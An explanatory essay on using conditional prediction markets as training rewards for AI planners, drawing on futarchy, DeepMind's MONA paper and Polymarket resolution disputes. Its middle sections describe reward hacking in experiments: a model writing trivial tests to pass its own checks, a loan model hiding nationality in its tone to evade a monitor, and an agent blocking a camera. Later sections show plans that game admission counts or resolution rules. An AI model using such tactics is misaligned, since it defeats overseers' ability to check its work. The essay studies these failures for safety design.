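# Conditional prediction markets as reward structures for AI systems: what they could incentivise and where they fail

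## Conditional prediction markets and AI reward: the basics

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to a future event, so the price can be read as a forecast. In a conditional prediction market, trades stand only if a stated condition is met, such as the adoption of a plan, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. The price then forecasts what would follow if the plan went ahead. Economists have proposed such markets for choosing government policies and business strategies. They may also be useful in training AI systems, because training needs rewards quickly and the consequences that matter often take years to appear. A conditional price is available at once, so a developer could use it as the reward.

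A hypothetical city has 60 emergency asthma admissions a year for every 10,000 residents. Its health department asks an AI system how to reduce that rate, and the system proposes two plans, A and B. A contract pays $1 if the rate in year five is 48 or lower, a cut of at least one fifth, and nothing otherwise. The contract trades at $0.55 on the condition that the city adopts plan A, and at $0.45 on the condition that it adopts plan B. The admissions rate is the outcome measure, the recorded quantity that determines whether the contract pays. The city actually wants its residents to have less severe asthma, and the admissions rate is only a proxy for that.

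### How a price becomes a forecast

If the city has already chosen plan A, traders are betting only on whether it succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis on training language models to forecast, describes the usual arrangement on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where a "Yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and a "No" share pays 100 cents if it does not. A trader who puts the chance of success at 70% expects an average of 70 cents from a "Yes" share that costs 55, a gain of 15 cents. A trader who puts it at 40% buys "No" at 45 cents and expects an average of 60.

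Buying "Yes" pushes the price up and buying "No" pushes it down. The price settles when nobody with money to spare expects to profit by moving it, and in that sense $0.55 means 55%. Robin Hanson, the economist who did most to develop the idea, describes this as a standing offer to pay anyone who spots a bias in the price and corrects it. In *Futarchy*, he argues that people who know little either stay out or lose their money and leave. In the asthma market, a pharmacist might know how many patients never collect their inhalers, and a school nurse might know which buildings have mould. Both can trade on what they know without having to persuade a committee.

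Prediction markets have a good record on the kinds of questions people have mostly used them for. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites research in which markets came closer than polls to the eventual result 74% of the time across five US presidential elections. Hanson also reports that racetrack odds improve on the forecasts of track experts, that orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and that internal markets at Hewlett Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. He concedes some flaws, including a bias on long shots where trading is expensive. But most of these questions settle within minutes or months, and the elections and commodities attract plenty of traders. A question about one city's asthma figure five years from now has neither advantage, so the record supports the mechanism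 in general but is weak evidence for this use of it.

Somebody must also declare the outcome and pay the holders, a step called resolution. For the asthma contract, that might be a health statistics office, and traders have to trust it before they will trade.

### Paying for accuracy

A city that wanted a forecast from one expert could pay by a formula instead of running a market. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if they expect to earn less from any other report. A payment that falls in proportion to the error is not proper, because an expert who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn more by reporting 100%.

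The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier rule, is the standard example. Let r be the reported probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The payment is

1 − (r − x)²

An expert who believes 70% and reports 70% receives 0.91 if the city hits its target and 0.51 if it misses, for an average of 0.79. Reporting 90% lowers the average to 0.75, and reporting 100% lowers it to 0.70. In general, if an expert believes p, reporting r lowers the average reward by (r − p)², so the loss is small for slight exaggerations and grows quickly for larger ones.

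Hanson extended this from one expert to many. The sponsor displays the current forecast and lets anyone replace it. Each trader who does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that this keeps the sponsor from paying twice for the same information. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who moves the asthma forecast from 55% to 70% gains about 0.11 if the city meets the target and loses about 0.19 if it does not. A trader who believes the probability is 70% should make this change, since it is worth 0.0225 on average, but one who believes it is 55% should not.

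Most people find it easier to trade shares than to submit probabilities, and an automated market maker provides the same incentives in that form. It is a program that always quotes a price, so a trader need not wait for somebody to take the other side. The program counts the shares it has sold and converts the count into a total cost, C. A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it, and the price of the next sliver of a share is the slope of C. One common version, which corresponds to a logarithmic scoring rule instead of the quadratic one, uses

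C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "Yes" and "No" shares sold and b is a number that the sponsor picks. Set b at $100 and the market opens at $0.50. Moving the price from $0.55 to $0.70 takes about 65 "Yes" shares, which cost about $41 in total because each one is slightly dearer than the last. The trader ends up about $24 ahead if the city hits the target and $41 behind if it misses.

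The sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, about $69 here, however many people trade. When traders deal only with each other, one person's gain is another's loss, and a well-informed trader may find nobody willing to take the other side. A market maker will take it, and the sponsor's potential loss serves as a subsidy for anyone who improves the forecast. The subsidy in this example is too small to interest anyone, though, because a trader who believes 70% and moves the price there expects to earn less than $5. With b at $10,000, the same trade would earn about $470 on average, and the sponsor would risk about $6,900.

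### When the condition fails

In the conditional version, the city has not yet chosen a plan, and two markets run side by side. Suppose one trader buys 100 "Yes" shares from another at $0.55 in the plan A market, and a third buys 100 at $0.45 in the plan B market.

| What happens | Plan A shares (cost $55) | Plan B shares (cost $45) |
|---|---|---|
| City adopts A, figure 48 or lower | Pay $100 | Refund of $45 |
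| City adopts A, figure above 48 | Pay nothing | Refund of $45 |
| City adopts B, figure 48 or lower | Refund of $55 | Pay $100 |
| City adopts B, figure above 48 | Refund of $55 | Pay nothing |
| City adopts neither | Refund of $55 | Refund of $45 |

Hanson calls these trades "called-off bets". The refund makes the price conditional. Suppose a trader thinks plan A has a 70% chance of working if the city adopts it, and there is a 30% chance that the city will. At 55 cents a share, the trader expects to gain 15 cents if the city adopts the plan and nothing otherwise, or 4.5 cents overall. The trader would still pay up to 70 cents, whatever the odds of adoption. Without the refund, a contract that paid only if the city both adopted plan A and hit the target would be worth 21 cents to the same trader, and its price would combine the chance of adoption with the chance that the plan works if adopted.

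This arithmetic depends on the assumption that adopting plan A reveals nothing new about its prospects. That assumption can fail when information arrives between the pricing and the decision. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson treats this problem as avoidable, but his critics take it more seriously.

A set of conditional markets, one for each available action, becomes a decision market when someone uses the prices to choose among the actions. Wang and Pfeiffer give the example of a company that must choose between marketing campaigns and needs a sales forecast for each. The decision rule is the procedure that turns prices into a choice. The simplest rule is to take the action with the highest price, which would be plan A in the city example, but this rule can give traders a reason to misreport.

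### Reward now for consequences later

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs. Some procedure assigns each output a number, and training adjusts the system to make higher-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the number measures.

An outcome reward based on the year-five result would seem ideal for the asthma planner, but it is impractical. Training takes a great many scored outputs, and each would need a city willing to adopt the plan and five years of waiting. The developer would have replaced the system long before the results came in. A panel of doctors could score the plans in an afternoon, but training would then favour plans that impress doctors on a quick reading. Those plans may be good, but the doctors lose nothing if they turn out badly.

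A price reward is a reward equal to the market's forecast, given before anyone knows the outcome. If plan A receives 0.55 and plan B receives 0.45, then over many such comparisons the system shifts towards plans like A. The reward is available quickly, and the traders who set it have bet money on the year-five record. But if they overrate a certain kind of plan, training will reinforce their mistake, and nothing will correct it until the contracts resolve.

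The actor is the AI system whose proposals earn the reward, and a trader is anyone who buys and sells in the market. Traders can also be AI systems, and most of the published training work has been on them. *FutureWorld* (2026), which presents a training environment for forecasting systems, describes earlier work that trained a mid-sized language model on more than 110,000 resolved Polymarket questions, using the quadratic score as the reward. The model's accuracy rose substantially. Market prices can also be used in training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using them alongside real outcomes, on the grounds that a model trained only to match the market will have trouble beating it. In one scheme it describes, if the market gave an event a 60% chance and the event happened, any forecast between 60% and 75% counts as correct.

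Those results do not carry over directly to the asthma planner. A forecaster under a proper scoring rule gains nothing by pushing the number up, but the planner's reward depends on the price, so it gains only when the price rises, whether because its plan is better or because traders have come to think it is.

Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests shortening the wait without a market by replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short-term ones, each of which developers can check soon after the AI answers.

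### From futarchy to AI training

Hanson began writing about prediction markets, which he called "idea futures", around 1990. In *Futarchy Details*, he recalls that the main example in his 1999 article "Decision Markets" was the effect on murder rates of laws that let people carry concealed guns. In 2000 he posted the first version of "Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?", which applied the same idea to running a whole government.

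He called that system futarchy. Voters, through their representatives, would define a measure of national welfare that officials could calculate after the fact. Speculators would bet on what the measure would be if a proposed policy became law, and on what it would be if the policy did not. The policy would become law if the first estimate was clearly higher. Hanson starts from the claim that governments often adopt policies that informed people could have told them were bad. He argues that putting the experts in charge would not help, because they might then serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A market lets anyone with knowledge act on it without being put in office. The scheme needs a welfare measure good enough to settle bets on. Hanson thought that gross domestic product, the total value of what a country produces for sale, might do as a start, and that legislators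 could add health, leisure, inequality and the environment.

His manifesto describes futarchy as untried. In *An Introduction to Futarchy*, Buterin (2014) identified decentralised autonomous organisations as a place to try it. Their rules run as code on a blockchain, so their members can test a new form of governance quickly.

The comparison with AI came from people worried about what a powerful optimiser does to an imperfect target. The forum post *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* asks why anyone who fears an AI system set to maximise a fixed measure would welcome a government that does much the same. One example in the comments is a parent who pays a neighbour to mind a child, then earns the money back by doing the neighbour's chores. Gross domestic product rises, but the same work gets done. Futarchy's defenders reply that voters can revise the measure, that the system moves at human speed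 and that people can ignore a ridiculous result. These replies are reasonable for a government but weaker for an AI system rewarded by market prices, because a training run can optimise against one fixed measure thousands of times before anybody checks the resulting plans.

The mid-2017 post "Futarchy Fix", which *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) listed among its new research, treated a working futarchy as an agent and examined whether its interests matched those of the people it governed. The post found that they might not, because traders can profit by causing unlikely events and nobody can collect on a bet about human extinction.

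*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes training AI systems by rewarding each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, without including the actual outcome in the reward. It lists prediction markets, tournaments and entire research projects as high-effort ways to produce the overseer's assessment, and notes that developers could use such slow methods in offline training. The paper mentions prediction markets only in passing, and none of its three case studies uses one.

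## Choosing whom to reward, and whether on price or on outcome

A developer could use the asthma contract to train an AI system in three ways. The developer could train the system as a planner and use the market price as its reward as soon as it has written a plan, or wait until year five and base the reward on the recorded admissions rate. The developer could also leave the planning to somebody else, train the system as a trader and reward it for accurate bets.

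Suppose the city will adopt plan A, which has a 55% chance of meeting the target and trades at $0.55. The table shows how much each system would gain from three changes. A better plan raises the true chance to 65%. A more persuasive plan leaves the true chance at 55% but convinces traders that it is 65%. A falsified record guarantees that the health office reports a rate of 48 or lower, however many residents are hospitalised.

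| | Better plan | More persuasive plan | Falsified record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that receives the price | 0.10, if traders notice the improvement | 0.10 | Nothing, unless traders expect it when they set the price |
| Planner that receives the outcome | 0.10 on average, in year five | Nothing | 0.45 on average, in year five |
| AI trader | 10 cents a share, by buying before others notice | 10 cents a share, by betting against the plan | 45 cents a share, on "Yes" shares bought at $0.55 |

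Traders lose money if they overpay for a persuasive plan, so they have a reason to look for its flaws. But a planner whose reward is the market price keeps that reward even if traders discover in year five that they overpaid.

A planner rewarded on the outcome gains nothing by fooling traders, and it would be rewarded for a good plan even if no trader understood it. However, its reward depends on a number that hospitals and officials will produce over five years, and it gains from anything that lowers that number.

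The trader has no stake in the residents' health, because it can make as much money from a bad plan as from a good one if the price is wrong. It produces forecasts rather than plans, so training an AI trader is mostly a way to supply the prices used to reward a planner. A developer should keep the two roles in separate systems, since a system with both could write a persuasive plan, collect the extra 0.10 and then bet against its own work. Even a separate trader may have reasons to distort prices once somebody uses them to make decisions.

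One argument for rewarding the planner on price is that it is faster than waiting for the outcome. Another is that a planner that has already received its reward gains nothing from tampering with hospital records. MONA, the Google DeepMind training method, builds this second idea into its training objective.

### Removing later rewards from the objective

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It applies to AI systems that work in steps, where each action affects what the system can do next. Suppose the planner first decides how hospitals will record breathing emergencies and then runs the asthma programme. At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected value of

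R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) + …

Here R(t) is the reward for the action at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The sum runs to the end of the task, so an early action gets credit for every later reward it helps bring about. In a blog post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-optimization" and say that most of the power of reinforcement learning normally comes from it. This foresight can also teach a system to prepare a reward hack several steps in advance.

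Myopic training keeps only R(t), which is the same as setting γ to zero. A planner trained like this would have no reason to prepare for later success of any kind, honest or dishonest. MONA therefore adds a second term:

R(t) + A(t)

The approval A(t) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training still rewards useful preparation, but only when the overseer recognises its value. To train a language model this way, Farquhar and colleagues split each attempt at a task into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward if the reward does not already include it, and apply the usual training update to each step separately.

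Suppose the overseer gives a reward of 0.6 for an honest recording system and 0.4 for a loose one that leaves out short hospital stays. In the next step, the planner can expect a reward of 0.5 for its admissions figure under the honest system and 0.9 under the loose one. Ordinary training with γ set to 1 adds the rewards from both steps, giving 1.1 for the honest system and 1.3 for the loose one, so the planner learns to choose the loose system. Under MONA, only the first reward counts towards this choice, so the planner learns to choose the honest system, even if the overseer has not worked out how the loose one would raise the later reward.

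### What the system has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues also state the difference as a theorem. In their diagram, arrows run from each variable to whatever it directly affects. A system has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts in its training.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state of the world and, through it, every later state until the task ends. Each state affects a reward that counts in training, so the system has an incentive to control every state and reward from then on. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. Its action still affects later states and rewards, but those don't count in training or affect anything that does.

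If the asthma planner receives a single reward, equal to the price on the day it submits its plan, it has no incentive to alter hospital records afterwards, but it does have an incentive to control the price. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA system can still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, and in a market the traders act as the raters.

The theorem covers only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues concede in their blog post that a system might acquire goals that differ from its reward and pursue a long scheme anyway, or that each step towards a reward hack might happen to look best to the overseer. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit inside one step. This is a serious limitation for the asthma planner, because a five-year plan with a single price is one very large step. The paper advises using steps small enough for the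 overseer to evaluate accurately, which would mean pricing parts of the plan separately. Each part would then need its own market, and its effect on the city's admissions might be too small for traders to estimate.

Farquhar and colleagues accept a market price as approval because it exists before the outcome does, so it cannot depend on what the action causes. The traders' earnings depend on the outcome, but the planner's reward does not if the developer records the price early enough. A price recorded in year three would reflect three years of admissions data, so a reward based on it would partly depend on outcomes.

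### Tests on code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three artificial tasks. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward counted towards an earlier action. For two of the tasks, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024.

In the test-writing task, the model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training.

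After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had produced a model that wrote correct but trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned whatever list it received. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

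Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, why MONA did not also lead to trivial tests, since these can be correct and are the easiest to write. Lindner replied that the grading model probably gave slightly higher marks to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He expects human overseers to behave similarly, because preparations for a reward hack usually look odd. MONA therefore needs an overseer who marks the preparation down a little, even without knowing its purpose. If honest and loose hospital recording both earned 0.6, training would not favour the honest system.

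In the loan task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The model earned 1 point for a right decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points. A separate monitoring model penalised any summary that hinted at nationality.

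The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 and was rarely penalised. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It summarised a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it described the same finances with suspicion. Changing the nationalities throughout the data sharply reduced the model's score. The MONA models scored close to 0.4, and the same change barely affected their scores.

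The researchers once accidentally made the monitor reward mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still communicated through tone. They think the model was probably reluctant to mention nationality even before training. So the experiment is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a hidden code, but weak evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

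In the camera task, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a simulated grid, usually four squares by four. It gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. It learned to do this when training optimised many steps ahead, but pushed in a single box when training optimised only one step ahead and the approval was accurate. When the approval contained random errors, training had to optimise further ahead for the agent to do the task well, but even with large errors the researchers could find a setting that gave good performance without reward hacking.

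MONA also worked on an agent that began by blocking the camera every time, and trained it to stop. However, the researchers calculated the approval from an agent that already behaved as they intended. A market would lack this advantage because traders would forecast the recorded score.

A variation on the loan task is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a market. The researchers kept the training myopic but had a frozen model, which training did not alter, decide on the loan after reading each summary. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Reward hacking returned. The model being trained again conveyed nationality through tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. A trader who could predict those decisions would have bid up the same summaries.

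These results come from short tasks that the researchers designed to make reward hacking easy to see. They also tried a task where two bidders could collude over a series of auctions, but ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on collusion, so they could not test whether MONA would have prevented it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

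### How a market compares with other sources of approval

The paper ranks six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Approval that depends more on what the AI system achieves tends to allow higher measured rewards but also leaves more room for reward hacking.

| Source of approval | What the system can gain from |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | Steps that would help the overseer |
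| The overseer judges how useful the step would be to the AI system | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
| A prediction market or research team makes the judgement | Anything the forecasters foresee, including tricks that the overseer misses |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | Nudging the overseer into completing a reward hack unknowingly |
| The AI system finishes the task in a simulator | Any reward hack that works in the simulator |
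| The AI system finishes the task for real | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning would reward |

The main experiments used direct judgements of each step, which are safer than a market. A market is still worth considering because an overseer can approve only of what they understand. For example, Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a program trained with MONA could have learned move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts initially thought the move was a blunder.

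Filan thinks this example overstates the drawback, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner was optimistic that such a program could go well beyond human play, since people can recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves. A market extends this by drawing on more people, such as the school nurse who knows which buildings have mould.

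The paper's appendix gives two mathematical results about how well MONA can perform. If the approval equals the future reward an expert would go on to earn, MONA with perfect training does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the future reward the best possible system would earn, MONA produces behaviour that is optimal under the ordinary objective. Farquhar and colleagues present this as proof that myopic training can in principle match ordinary training. But when the reward is flawed, the optimal behaviour may be a reward hack, and approval based on perfect forecasts of that reward would then train the system to perform the hack.

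This could happen even if prices were imperfect at first. Suppose a planner works in several steps and receives a price for each one. Traders forecast what the current planner will earn, training improves the planner against those prices, and traders then forecast what the improved planner will earn. If the forecasts are exact and the setting is simple enough, this loop is policy iteration, a textbook method that ends at the optimum of the ordinary objective. Myopic training would slow the planner's progress towards a reward hack, but accurate prices would still reward steps towards it.

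### When accurate traders endorse a bad plan

Farquhar and colleagues use the loan task to warn about markets. If an overseer asked a market to judge the summaries, some traders might notice that the tone revealed nationality. They would predict a high reward and bid up the price without mentioning that the overseer did not want this. The overseer would then pass the high price on as approval and unknowingly reinforce the hidden code.

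In the interview, Filan described a dangerous middle range of knowledge, in which an overseer foresees that a trick will earn a high reward but fails to see that the trick is bad. An overseer who does not foresee the reward will not approve the trick, and neither will one who foresees the reward and understands the trick. Lindner thought human overseers would seldom be in the middle range, but he agreed that a prediction market could be.

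A market may reward a plan for gaming its target even when traders fully understand the trick. Suppose plan C tells hospitals to keep patients with breathing trouble under observation for a day instead of admitting them. The patients receive the same care, but many no longer count as admissions. This clause raises the plan's chance of meeting the admissions target from 40% to 90%. If no trader notices it, plan C trades at about $0.40 and loses to plan A at $0.55. But a trader who notices it and has enough money can profitably buy until plan C's price reaches $0.90.

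The trader has made no mistake, because the contract pays on recorded admissions and plan C will probably reduce them. A doctor on a panel who understood the clause could mark the plan down, but a trader who understands it profits by buying. Recruiting better-informed traders would therefore make the market a worse way to reward the planner in this case.

The same applies to tampering that has not happened yet. Once the planner has its reward, it gains nothing by altering the hospital records. But if traders expect the planner, or an official who wants to look successful, to alter them later, the price will already include the effect. A price reward therefore rewards the planner only for tricks that traders foresee, and does so before they happen.

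A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues objected to using a prediction market as the overseer. The commenter argued that MONA is meant to let people follow what the system is doing, and that people often cannot interpret a market. Perhaps no single person would understand the plan, or traders might correctly guess that it leads to whatever counts as a good outcome without knowing how. Someone replied by citing the paper's warning and agreed that, with a market, it is no longer accurate to say that individual humans understand the strategy.

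A pharmacist and a school nurse might each understand part of a plan, and the price could be right even though nobody could explain the whole plan. This is useful in a forecast, but it removes MONA's main reason for trusting the approval. An overseer could restore some of that trust by refusing to pass on a high price until somebody explains it. Another commenter similarly suggested that human raters mark down any step they could not follow, even a correct one. For plan C, a reviewer would have to find out that the price was $0.90 because of the observation clause. The review would take time and would reject some good plans that nobody could explain.

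Comparing prices with results would not reveal the problem, because the market's forecast will look excellent if plan C meets its target. The researchers caught reward hacking in their own experiments by using tests that the model had not written and changing one detail of the loan applications. The city could similarly track asthma deaths and missed school days, which do not affect the contract. It could also open another market on plan C without the observation clause. If that version traded at $0.40, the overseer would know that more than half of the original price came from a change in how hospitals count their patients.

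## Defining the outcome and settling the market

Plan C gained from the rule that separates a hospital admission from a day under observation. A planner rewarded on price has a reason to look for such rules, so the wording of the contract helps determine what the planner learns. Traders will read the contract just as closely, because the exchange pays them according to its wording, even if the city meant something else.

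### Writing the contract

A first draft of the asthma contract might read:

> This contract pays $1 if the city's hospitals have 48 or fewer emergency asthma admissions per 10,000 residents in year five, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the city has 500,000 residents, and 2,600 of them go into hospital with asthma in year five. The rate is 52 per 10,000, so the city has missed its target. Any of the following administrative changes would still let holders of "Yes" shares claim their dollar.

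| Change before year five | How "Yes" holders get to 48 or lower | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals adopt new diagnostic codes, which put 300 of the cases under another illness | Count 2,300 cases, a rate of 46 | Define asthma by the codes in use when the market opened |
| A city hospital merges with one outside the city, which now admits 400 of the residents | Count only admissions inside the city: 2,200, a rate of 44 | Count patients by home address, wherever they go into hospital |
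| The city absorbs a suburb with 100,000 people and 250 cases | Count the enlarged city: 2,850 cases among 600,000 people, a rate of 47.5 | Fix the boundary on the day the market opens |

The first repair is the most expensive because hospitals stop recording the old codes once they switch, so someone would have to reread a sample of patient files to estimate the old figure.

The contract also needs separate deadlines for the event and the evidence. In late May 2026 the company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin but did not file notice of the sale until 1 June. Polymarket had one contract on a sale by 31 May and another on a sale by 30 June. According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*, the May contract referred to the date of the sale, but Polymarket added a note that confirmation from outside the period did not qualify. Coin Insider reported that the same sale led to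 different outcomes in the two markets. An asthma patient admitted in the last week of December could cause the same problem, since the paperwork might not arrive until spring.

Published figures also change. Kalshi ran a market on the size of the audience for the 2025 Oscars. The market was to settle when a major news source published a number. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, *The New York Times* published a figure within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi paid out on the first figure.

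A better asthma contract would be longer:

> This contract pays $1 if residents had 48 or fewer (before rounding) emergency asthma admissions per 10,000 people from 1 January to 31 December of year five, and nothing otherwise. Residents are people living inside the boundary on the attached map, wherever they are admitted. Asthma means any diagnosis with a code on the attached list. If hospitals have changed codes, the health statistics office will estimate the figure under the old list from a random sample of files. Any hospital stay longer than four hours counts as an admission. The office's figure as it stands on 30 September of year six is final. If there is no figure by then, a panel of three named people will estimate one from hospital records by 31 December. If they cannot, the exchange will refund all trades.

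The four-hour clause stops plan C, although a later plan might send patients home after three hours and fifty minutes. The refund clause also has a drawback, because it makes the price a forecast conditional on somebody being able to produce a figure, and a city with terrible results might be less likely to produce one.

The threshold matters more for training than for betting. Suppose plan D would certainly cut the rate from 60 to 49, while plan E has an even chance of cutting it to 47 or leaving it at 60. The contract would be worth nothing under plan D and $0.50 under plan E, so a planner trained on those prices would learn to prefer the gamble, even though plan D cuts the rate more on average. A contract that paid on a scale, from nothing at a rate of 60 to $1 at a rate of 40, would be worth $0.55 under plan D and about $0.33 under plan E. Disputes would also matter less, because one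 admission more or less would change the payment by a fraction of a cent.

### Who decides

Contracts are easiest to settle with an official statistic. The health statistics office would publish the admissions rate anyway, and anyone can check whether it is below 48. But a published number can be wrong. Protos describes a Polymarket contract on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts, with a tracking website as the source. The website showed more than $3 billion, but the total relied on false claims by the department. Whoever settled the market had to choose between following its wording and judging what the department had actually cut.

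A named judge can handle situations that the contract's wording doesn't cover. At Kalshi, staff check each outcome against sources named in advance and refer ambiguous cases to an Outcome Review Committee, as *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* describes. This process is quick, and traders know who is responsible, but they have to trust the company that wrote the contract. The city could instead appoint a panel with no stake in the market, perhaps a lung specialist, a hospital statistician and a retired judge. A panel is affordable for one contract, but a developer training on ten thousand contracts could not convene one for each.

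*Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket's prices, describes how the site settles disputed outcomes by vote. Somebody proposes an outcome, and any participant can dispute it during a challenge window. If nobody does, the proposal stands. Otherwise, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a beauty contest in which each judge tries to pick the contestant whom the other judges will pick. Voters usually choose the true answer because it is usually the easiest one for strangers to agree on. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those that settled through UMA.

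The vote failed in March 2025, in a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the price of "Yes" went from 9% to 100% within about a day, although there was no official agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, "Yes" holders pressed for a ruling while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee recommended "No" with two minutes left, which was too late for voters to switch, and then changed the recommendation to match the winning side. The final vote was 99% "Yes". Polymarket admitted that the ruling was unexpected but refused refunds.

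*SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, warns that votes to settle disputed markets can fail when an attacker stands to gain more from a wrong ruling than the system's security can withstand. At the time, five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes, and 13 controlled enough to pass a ruling. A Wall Street Journal investigation, carried in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had money on the result. One such voter defended the practice by saying that people with nothing at stake spend at most five minutes on research. The foundation that oversees UMA told the newspaper it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation.

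AI judges are much cheaper. *Design and Evaluation* mentions one that costs about half a cent per ruling and is right roughly 90% of the time. In the thesis's own test, three small or older language models read the same web pages about 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already settled. A vote weighted by the models' confidence matched Kalshi's ruling 83.43% of the time. Letting the models debate lowered this to about 76%, because confident models persuaded others to abandon correct answers. All three agreed with high confidence on only 47% of the questions, but on those they matched Kalshi 97.87% of the time. The thesis suggests letting AI settle such questions and sending the rest to people.

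*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested models on a harder set of 259 disputed Polymarket contracts. The best model agreed with the token holders 89.58% of the time. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, since a model that was right about a contract like the minerals deal would be scored as wrong. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but a model with web access may have used later information.

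For the asthma contract, the statistics office should determine the outcome, and the panel should rule on cases the contract's wording doesn't cover. An AI judge could help settle the large number of contracts used in training, but a planner trained on its rulings might learn which phrases tend to win favourable rulings, especially if the two systems are similar.

### Traders forecast the ruling

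According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, a 2025 Polymarket contract would pay "Yes" if Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he attended a NATO event in a black jacket and matching trousers. The BBC called the outfit a suit, but UMA's voters had decided in May that a similar outfit was not one.

According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the Zelenskyy suit market first settled as "Yes" and then, after nine days and several disputes, as "No". Traders exchanged $242 million in total, some $138 million of it (more than 57%) after the market should have settled. The photographs were already public by then, so this later trading was about how the voters would rule. A UMA community member quoted by DL News argued that even the voters' own opinion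 didn't matter, because the criteria depended on whether the media believed the outfit was a suit.

*Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that a price in such a market combines the chance of the event with expectations about the ruling, and that a casual reader cannot separate them. Let q be the chance that the city really meets its asthma target. Let a be the chance that the judge rules "Yes" if it does, and f the chance that the judge rules "Yes" if it does not. The contract is worth

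qa + (1 − q)f

If q is 0.55, a is 0.98 and f is 0.10, the price should be about $0.58. A better plan that raises q to 0.65 adds about 9 cents. But a plan that leaves q unchanged and makes the records ambiguous, raising f to 0.40, adds 13.5 cents. The planner could do this by moving asthma care into a new kind of clinic that might or might not count as a hospital. Traders would see the ambiguity and bid the price up, and training would reinforce this kind of plan.

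The low rate of disputes on Polymarket is not very reassuring, because people wrote those contracts for betting and nobody was training a system to find gaps in them. Screening the wording in advance may not help much. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 1,098 contracts, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes mostly arise from later events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation.

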